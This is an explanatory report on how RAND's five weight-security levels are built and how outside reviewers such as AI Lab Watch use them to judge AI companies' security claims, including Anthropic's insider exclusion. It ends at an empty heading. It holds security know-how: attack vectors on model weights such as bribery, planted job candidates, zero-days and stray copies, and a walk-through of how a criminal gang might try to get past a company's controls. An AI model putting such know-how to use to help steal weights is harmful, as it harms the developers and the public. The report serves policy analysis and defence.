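# How outside watchers judge AI companies' model-weight security against RAND's five levels

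## What do RAND's five security levels measure?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their most capable models on guarded servers and let customers use the models only over the internet. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights from theft. It runs from security level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to security level 5 (SL5), which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Outside watchers, above all Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch, have since used the scale to judge what AI companies say about their security.

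### What a thief gains

A company that hosts a model can watch for dangerous requests, close the accounts behind them, and train the model to refuse. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND work, explained why these safeguards fail once the weights are stolen. The company can monitor only its own service, and the thief runs the model somewhere else. The stolen model still has its training to refuse, but a little further training (fine-tuning) removes it.

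Weights are also attractive to steal because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) once the weights exist. A thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training, though RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights. When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives, Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. A country racing for economic advantage might care, he said, but someone who wants to use a model for something terrible can do so whether or not a better one exists elsewhere.

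RAND chose to study weights partly because it thought developers could protect them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and few employees need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, which makes it harder to protect. Because RAND focused on weights, the scale leaves out sabotage of a model, misuse through the ordinary service and theft of research ideas. It also leaves out models whose developers publish the weights, since publication ends the developer's control, as Khawam (2026) noted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

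### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. Several AI companies have tried to settle this in advance with a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the company will apply as its models grow more dangerous. A capability threshold is a model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several, including AI that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. For the second, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", though it does not commit to that on its own. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,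 Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

RAND wrote its scale with these policies in mind. In 2024 the policies often named the kinds of attacker a model should withstand, but according to RAND they had no concrete plans for the security measures this would require. Without those details, a promise to be secure against cybercriminals is hard to check.

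### From attackers to levels

RAND (2024) built the scale largely from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, so the scale outsiders now use to judge these companies is based in good part on the views of the companies' own staff. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

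Nevo and his co-authors sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind each operation. The categories mark points along a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of the weaker ones. Each security level is the protection needed against the category with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of one such operation | Typical measures in the benchmark |
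|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
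| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which protects weights while in use; four independent security layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent security layers |

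The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has the measures of the three levels below it as well.

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, and differ mainly in how much priority the state gives the operation. An OC4 operation is routine work for a major intelligence service. It draws on hackers, human intelligence officers and people who can break into buildings, with legal cover and access to intercepted communications. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a nation cares about most, with staff whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Whether a state would treat stealing a leading AI model's weights as routine or top priority is a judgement about what that state wants, which the scale does not cover.

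OC3 is unusual because it combines outside criminals with insiders, meaning employees or contractors with legitimate access to company systems, whether malicious, coerced or impersonated. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both, so a company that could keep out every criminal gang but not a disgruntled researcher would fall short of SL3.

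RAND then identified 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. RAND included a vector if its team found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public.

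Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An operation succeeds if it makes progress towards the weights, even if the attacker is still far from stealing them.

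A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. The examples below use scores from RAND's table, and the last column applies this rule to them.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using an individual zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
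| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Nine of the 38 attack vectors in the table score 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (the count in RAND's text is eight). They include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's electricity use, timing or stray emissions. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

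The rule tolerates some risk, because a score of 1 allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each score also applies to a single operation, and RAND pointed out that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent.

RAND adjusted the lists over several rounds of expert comment, partly to account for how measures interact and for the value of redundant layers, so the lists do not always follow the rule. For example, extra, less secure copies of sensitive data score 2 even for amateurs, so the rule would call for a defence at SL1. But the SL1 benchmark only requires, in general terms, that sensitive data remain internal, and monitoring of weight copies across the network first appears at SL2.

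### A level is an outcome, a benchmark is a list

Each level has a definition and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. The definition describes an outcome. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insiders. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for achieving that outcome. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list, implement half of them badly, and still lose its weights to a criminal gang. In principle, it could also achieve the outcome with somewhat different measures. RAND suggested using a benchmark to see whether an organisation "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a level, rather than doing similar things in its own way. Missing many measures is therefore fairly good evidence that a company is below a level, while having all of them is weaker evidence that it has reached that level.

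The main reason is that the vectors are often separate paths to the same weights. RAND gives the example of a system whose security is comprehensive except that less secure copies of the weights exist elsewhere. An attacker who finds one of those copies bypasses the encryption, guards and monitoring around the original. RAND scored this vector at 5 for OC4 attackers against an average technology company, meaning a better than 80 percent chance of success. Spending more on the main system doesn't protect the stray copy, just as better software security doesn't prevent an employee from being bribed. Averaging a company's strengths and weaknesses would miss this, since one bad gap can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

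Similarly, small risks from individual employees add up when many of them have access to the weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees and gives them all full read access to the weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. This is why the SL3 benchmark focuses so heavily on reducing the number of people with access and on interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level.

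### How firm is the scale?

RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them to inform security teams and expected to have to correct them. No auditor certifies a company as SL3 based on the 2024 text, which lacks the pass mark and testing procedure an auditor would need.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed only slightly over how strict SL3 should be and which measures it should include. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the SL4 and SL5 lists are mostly wasted effort, and if the second is right, no one can reach SL5. In the feasibility scores, too, the experts agreed far less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about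 what weaker attackers can do. So a claim that a company falls short of SL2 is better supported than a claim about exactly what SL4 would take.

Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They overwhelmingly agreed that sound, modern security foundations are important and that confidential computing is the next strategic step. As of mid-2024, confidential computing was not ready for production but was feasible in the near term.

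RAND also gave reasons to think it had underestimated states. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any count of publicly known attacks is too low. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it harder to protect itself from its own government, if that government were willing to act against it at home.

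The definition of SL5 reflects some of this doubt. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, while the definitions of levels 1 to 4 use "can likely thwart." In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." Several of the required measures did not yet exist as products, and carrying out all of them would probably take help from the national security community. Later work on the engineering includes RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models.

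### SL is not ASL

Two other sets of numbered levels can be confused with RAND's five. One is also from RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out "insight security levels", a parallel scale for research techniques and know-how. It also renames the original levels "weight security levels" but keeps their 2024 definitions. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its research ideas.

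RAND's levels are more often confused with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These are one company's internal tiers, and they cover more than theft. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy used them to set standards for testing and deployment as well as security, according to the summary in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. ASL-3 has a Deployment Standard for misuse by customers and a separate Security Standard for theft of the weights. Only the Security Standard is comparable to RAND's levels, and it does not match SL3. In May 2025, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team.

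Anthropic's 2026 policy uses both scales. For AI that could help expert-backed teams develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, and in the next column it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND SL4. The difference between the 3 and the 4 is not meaningful because ASLs and SLs are different scales.

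## How do outside watchers judge security they cannot inspect?

RAND's benchmarks work best for spotting missing measures, but outsiders can rarely use them this way because they can't tell whether a company lacks a measure or hasn't disclosed it. Specialists have the same problem. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, which is working out what SL5 would require, said that the companies' current levels were not public and gave her own estimate. Outside watchers therefore rely on what the companies publish.

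### How AI Lab Watch reaches a verdict

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 to track what AI companies do about safety, and he based his judgements on public documents. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He says he is motivated by a fear that future AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In September 2025 he announced that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return or hand it to someone else.

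His posts follow a fairly consistent method, shown most clearly in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025). Until a few months before that post, the companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so their security mattered less. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. From then on, the case for safety depended on keeping the weights away from extremists.

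Stein-Perlman starts with each company's safety framework and the reports it publishes with new models. The frameworks mostly contain promises and the reports describe what the company says it has done, so neither demonstrates the company's security. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, he asked companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments, and to demonstrate their good actions as well as announce them.

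Next he checks which attackers a company says it can stop. xAI said its security was enough to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. OpenAI did not name any kind of attacker.

Stein-Perlman then matches the claim to one of RAND's levels. DeepMind's framework uses those levels directly, but he has to translate other companies' claims. A claim to stop criminal groups roughly corresponds to SL3, provided it also covers insiders. If a company excludes many insiders, he discounts its claim about outsiders too, because many outside attackers can hack an insider and use that person's access. If a company doesn't say which attackers it can stop, he guesses the level.

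The fourth step is to ask what supports the claim. Neither DeepMind nor xAI justified its security claim, yet Stein-Perlman found DeepMind's claim that it had put SL2 security in place "totally credible" and xAI's claim "very implausible". He reasoned that few technology companies are as secure as xAI claimed to be, and that xAI had shown nothing to suggest it was ahead of its competitors. His judgments depend largely on what he expects technology companies to normally achieve. This is a sensible way to treat unsupported claims, but someone with different expectations could read the same documents and disagree.

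When a company promises future security, he looks for a plan detailed enough to be believable and some way to hold the company to it. In a separate post on the companies' security plans, AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's standard was so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company was meeting it.

Finally, Stein-Perlman compares the company's apparent level with the level he thinks its models need. In August 2025 he put the required level at SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them. RAND's scale describes how strong a defence is but doesn't specify how strong a given model's defence should be. His judgement that a company falls short therefore combines an estimate of its security with his own view of how dangerous its models are, and a critic could accept the estimate but reject that view.

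### The July 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman also scored seven companies in seven categories. One of them, "Prep for extreme security", covers whether a company is preparing to protect its weights and code by the time AI massively boosts research and development, "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". That is close to RAND's description of an OC5 attacker, so the target is in effect SL5, with code added. The category carried 12 percent of the total weight. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores as of 13 July:

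| Company | Prep for extreme security | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

These percentages measure how much public evidence Stein-Perlman found that a company was preparing for a very demanding security target at some future date, not the chance that it could fend off a thief. A company could score zero and still have solid defences against criminals today. DeepMind's two-point lead over Anthropic is not evidence that DeepMind's weights were harder to steal that summer.

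The security scores also had almost no effect on the ranking. DeepMind's 5 percent, at a weight of 12 percent, contributed 0.6 of a point to its overall score of 21. The weight doesn't measure how much of the total danger Stein-Perlman thought came from theft, because he set the weights partly by importance and partly by how much information the criteria captured, and outsiders can see little of a company's security. By the last version of the scorecard, some scores in other categories had moved by several points, but the security scores were the same as in July.

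Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers. When he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another commenter asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. In the security category, full marks would presumably mean convincing preparation for SL5, but it is unclear what a company would have to do to get from 3 to 5 percent.

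### What other reviews measure

Several other outside groups have scored AI companies, though none against RAND's levels. Each group covered something that Stein-Perlman's comparison misses.

Outside watchers can check whether a company's own publications show that it kept its promises. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One of the eight commitments was to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. Three of these concern weights: storing and handling them in a secure environment, running an insider threat programme, and limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. A company earned a point only if its publications up to the end of 2024 showed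 that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments, averaging 17 percent against 52 percent across all of them, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three each. The paper's text lists Palantir among the zeros, while its detailed table gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero. The average is low either way, but some of the zeros are weak evidence of poor security. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the White House had asked for the same commitments from companies that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

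The study's strength is that it applied one explicit, repeatable test to 16 companies. But the test only checks whether a practice exists. It cannot distinguish an insider-threat programme that would catch a bribed engineer from one that would not, which is a difference RAND's levels are meant to capture.

A second review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025), scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from things that at least one competitor already does.

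Protection against theft is only a small part of that total. It falls under risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and other ways of showing that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent. The review is more useful for judging whether a company is likely to keep its security promises. Stelling and colleagues looked at who makes the decisions, who checks them, and whether the company commits to pausing if its safeguards aren't ready. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who had the final say. A company could promise SL4 in such a framework and drop the promise later without clearly breaking its own rules. The team acknowledged that the review assessed whether commitments were present, not how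 good they were, and that a company's documents may not match its practice.

The most recent scores come from the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. AI experts graded companies on a range of safety and security topics, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine companies earned better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index is a year newer than Stein-Perlman's scorecard and reflects a panel's judgement rather than one person's. But these are overall grades, which a company could raise without changing how it guards its weights, so they can't be translated into a security level.

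### What silence and promises are worth

All of these reviews reward companies for publishing information, but a company can have good reason not to describe its defences in detail, since doing so would help a thief. Well-defended and badly defended companies may therefore look much the same from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of well-defended companies and 90 percent of badly defended ones publish nothing useful about their security. Someone who thinks a company is equally likely to be well or badly defended, and then learns that it publishes nothing useful, should raise the chance that it is badly defended from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

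Some evidence suggests that public scoring misses good security. When Stein-Perlman launched his site, a commenter objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman said he shared this impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and he asked for suggestions. Another commenter said that Google uses physical keys for logging in and that other companies don't reliably do even that, but wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like.

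A company that won't confirm the basics of its security deserves more suspicion than one that withholds the details. A thief learns very little from hearing that an insider threat programme exists, but could learn a lot from an explanation of how it picks out suspects. Wang and colleagues accepted that full openness could weaken security, but noted that at least one company had publicly met each of their three indicators.

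Promises are easy to make, and whether they should count came up in the 2024 online discussion of Stein-Perlman's first scorecard. One commenter thought it unfair to mark companies down for lacking safeguards that their current, less dangerous models didn't yet need, and argued that a credible plan to add them later should be enough. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, and suggested that a company might earn the points by demonstrating that it could implement a safeguard and had a good plan to do so. The commenter then made an exception for security, saying a company should have to demonstrate that its weights are actually secure. The commenter could think of no fully convincing way for a company to show only that it could secure them. The closest option was to set up a server that runs a model and have well-funded professional testers try to break in, which would cover part of the problem.

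The commenter was right to treat security differently. A company can add a filter for dangerous requests fairly quickly, but strong protection for weights may depend on buildings, hardware and staff vetting that take years to arrange. If so, a company that still has only a plan when the dangerous model arrives will be too late to protect it. In line with this view, Anthropic and DeepMind scored only 3 and 5 percent on the 2025 scorecard, although both had published plans for stronger security.

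Laws could make companies' promises more informative. Stelling and colleagues write that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and a company that fears fines may promise less.

Even a secure company that is willing to be transparent would struggle to prove its security. Stein-Perlman made this point in a footnote to the AI Lab Watch post on security plans, and concluded that each company has good reason to suspect its competitors of cutting corners.

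Security claims are harder to test at higher levels. To test a claim to SL3, a company could hire ten experienced professionals for several months, which is about the scale of an OC3 operation. If they failed to steal the weights, that would be decent evidence for the claim, though another team might have succeeded. A claim to SL5 can't be tested this way because nobody can hire the equivalent of an OC5 operation. The absence of any known theft doesn't prove that the weights are secure either, since a capable state would try to take them without the company noticing.

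### What an outside reviewer could add

An outsider with access to confidential information could settle some of this. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. It also provides for outside experts to review these reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Whether a review is mandatory depends partly on how capable the models are. When Anthropic introduced the policy, it said that its models did not yet require one.

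Such a reviewer could see which attackers Anthropic had left out of its claims, what evidence it had for the rest, and whether the redactions hid weaknesses or just details useful to a thief. That would make the company's omissions much easier to interpret. But the reviewer would still be reading the company's own account. If a forgotten copy of the weights sat on a poorly guarded server, the people who wrote the report might not know about it, and then its readers wouldn't either.

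*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding approach, in which auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify a company's claims about safety and security and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor who could inspect the network might find a forgotten copy of the weights, and could check each measure in RAND's benchmarks. This would work best for SL2 and SL3. RAND's experts disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5 that, without a government's help, an auditor would be checking a company against a list that may be wrong.

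## How secure are the companies now, by their own claims and by outside estimates?

Outside estimates from 2025 mostly put the leading AI companies between SL2 and SL3, and those from 2026 put them at about SL3 or just below. Security at that level should stop opportunistic hackers and perhaps criminal gangs, but not a state. Anthropic agrees that its own weights are not secure against states. It is harder to judge whether the companies can keep out criminals, as some of them claim.

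### Four claims from August 2025

The models in Stein-Perlman's August 2025 review, which he thought needed SL3, included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4. AI Lab Watch gave these claims and verdicts:

| Company | Its claim | Stein-Perlman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams | Adequate if true, but it leaves out many insiders, which he called dubious |
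| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks; names no attackers | His guess is slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but too low for these models |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | Very implausible |

No company had credibly claimed the level he thought its models needed. He doubted xAI's claim partly because even Google doesn't claim to be that secure. He also cited a news report, from the day of xAI's claim, that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. Chat logs and model weights have different defences, so the leak is only weak evidence about the security of the weights.

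Even SL3 might not keep the weights from extremists, because a more sophisticated thief could steal them and then sell, publish or carelessly store them, as Stein-Perlman observed in a footnote. Anthropic asks for less than SL3 at this stage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of models that can help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That is close to RAND's description of the attackers SL2 should stop, so someone who accepts Anthropic's recommendation could think DeepMind's SL2 was enough.

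### What Anthropic has said since

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described a programme to protect its weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It listed three exceptions: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It wrote that stopping states and these insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

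Anthropic kept those limits in its second Risk Report, in August. According to the summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar. It also gave three reasons why protecting weights will get harder: its models run in more data centres, owned by providers whose security varies; attackers' abilities grow faster than defences; and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as companies close the other routes to a model's abilities.

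One of those other routes is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026, US agencies said that six China-based companies had used it on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to steal the weights.

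The February report also lists ten security controls. They are easiest to understand with a hypothetical example, in which a criminal gang tries to reach the weights through an engineer.

The gang might start with a fake login page, but the engineer logs in with a hardware key that works only on the real site. It might instead steal the credentials of an active session, but Anthropic's systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, accept only approved devices, and make holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. To guard against malware, the engineer's laptop runs only pre-approved software.

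If the gang gets past all that, it still faces a divided network, where access to one part doesn't give access to the rest. A second employee has to approve any request for the weights, storage rules block copies to places outside the company's perimeter, and a central system watches for unusual activity. The last obstacle is a limit on how fast data can leave. The list doesn't give the actual limit, but at 100 megabits per second a two-terabyte file would take about 44 hours to copy, and at 10 megabits per second more than 18 days. The limit slows the theft, which helps only if someone notices the copying.

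This account is much more detailed than a bare claim to be secure, but it is still Anthropic's own. In the August version, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether those limitations are minor or serious.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It does commit to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now. Because that is a commitment about effort, a company could keep it while its weights became easier to steal.

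### The insider exclusion

An employee with access to the weights already has a valid key, an approved laptop and a connection to the right network, so they have far fewer defenses to get past than a hypothetical criminal gang would. RAND's SL3 covers the threat from such an employee, but Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard mostly doesn't.

Until 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company then widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. In the February 2026 report, it means anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so a junior engineer who could make such a request would count.

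Stein-Perlman thought the exclusion probably applied to many employees. An outside gang might hack any of them, so his objection casts doubt on Anthropic's claim about organised crime.

Anthropic's published reason was that stolen weights account for little of the danger from amateurs. On this view, the danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and few employees could steal its weights.

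This may be a fair answer to worries about disloyal staff, but it doesn't meet the objection. A gang needs to take over only one loyal employee's account, so the relevant number is how many people have access. RAND remarked that defences against insiders also stop attackers who pose as insiders. When Anthropic stopped requiring such defences, it therefore also weakened its case that it can stop some of the outsiders it still claims to stop. Theft can also lead to widespread use, because a gang that steals the weights can publish them.

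Anthropic could make a better reply by pointing to the ten controls. Several of them make it hard for a hacker with an employee's password to get that employee's access, so the company might be secure against hacked insiders but still exposed to willing ones. This reply is weaker if the gang takes over the employee's own laptop, and it fails if the gang pays the employee, a method RAND's experts scored 4 out of 5 for criminal syndicates.

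Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after changing the standard. From this timing, Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic had made the change because it couldn't meet the old version. There are other possible explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. But Anthropic's later statement supports him. In 2025 it argued that protection against these insiders wasn't needed for the danger in question, and in February 2026 it wrote that such protection was beyond what it had achieved.

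A related dispute concerns the outside companies whose computers run Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's weights can be no safer than those computers. It argues that Anthropic committed to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at companies that host its weights, but probably can't withstand a team that controls the hardware, so it is probably breaking its own policy.

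One reply defended the policy by arguing that the May 2025 change had already put this threat out of scope. That would answer the charge against Anthropic only if "insiders" includes employees of its suppliers, which few readers of the policy would guess. That reading would also make the exclusion much broader. One critic in the discussion thought hundreds of people had the opportunity and motive to access the weights, including some at companies whose interests conflict with Anthropic's.

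### Estimates from outside

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on some SL4 measures. She said others were much lower. She also mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which the SL2 benchmark rules out. If any company she counted as finishing SL2 still did this, it had not yet met one of that level's more basic requirements.

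About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the website Attack Surface AI, put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 without showing how it reached that figure. The rating looks slightly generous for Anthropic, since RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders whom Anthropic says it can't reliably stop. By its own account, Anthropic has most of the protection SL3 requires against outsiders but only part of what it requires against insiders.

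The most recent estimate fits that reading. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, placed both below SL3. The difference matters because Stein-Perlman thought the much weaker models of 2025 already needed SL3.

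These reviews may be better evidence than the earlier estimates, since the reviewers could have seen systems that outsiders can't. But the sources are anonymous, and neither retelling makes clear who carried out the reviews or how they tested security.

The estimates seem to show companies moving from SL2 towards SL3 over time. I wouldn't put much weight on the trend, because different people assessed different sets of companies, and reasonable people could easily differ by half a level. The models that the companies have to protect have certainly changed. The Attack Surface AI essay argues that any model a company uses internally that is riskier than its best public model now needs protection against at least OC4 attackers, which means at least SL4. If that is right, the companies may be further from the level they need than they were in 2025, even if their security has improved.

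Anthropic does have some SL4 protections. According to the essay, the rule that employees' devices run only pre-approved software is an SL4 measure, but the limit on outgoing data is only a step towards another, because Anthropic enforces it in its network and SL4 calls for limits in hardware. An attacker who takes over the network software might be able to lift the limit.

A few such measures don't add up to SL4, because an attacker can take a route they don't cover. Anthropic's own roadmap describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Approved-software rules don't stop a spy who applies for a job, and Anthropic's standard excludes the "sophisticated insider" that a spy would become if hired onto the right team. Confidential computing, which the SL4 benchmark requires, isn't among Anthropic's ten controls, though the company presents them as notable controls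 and may have others.

### The 2026 incidents

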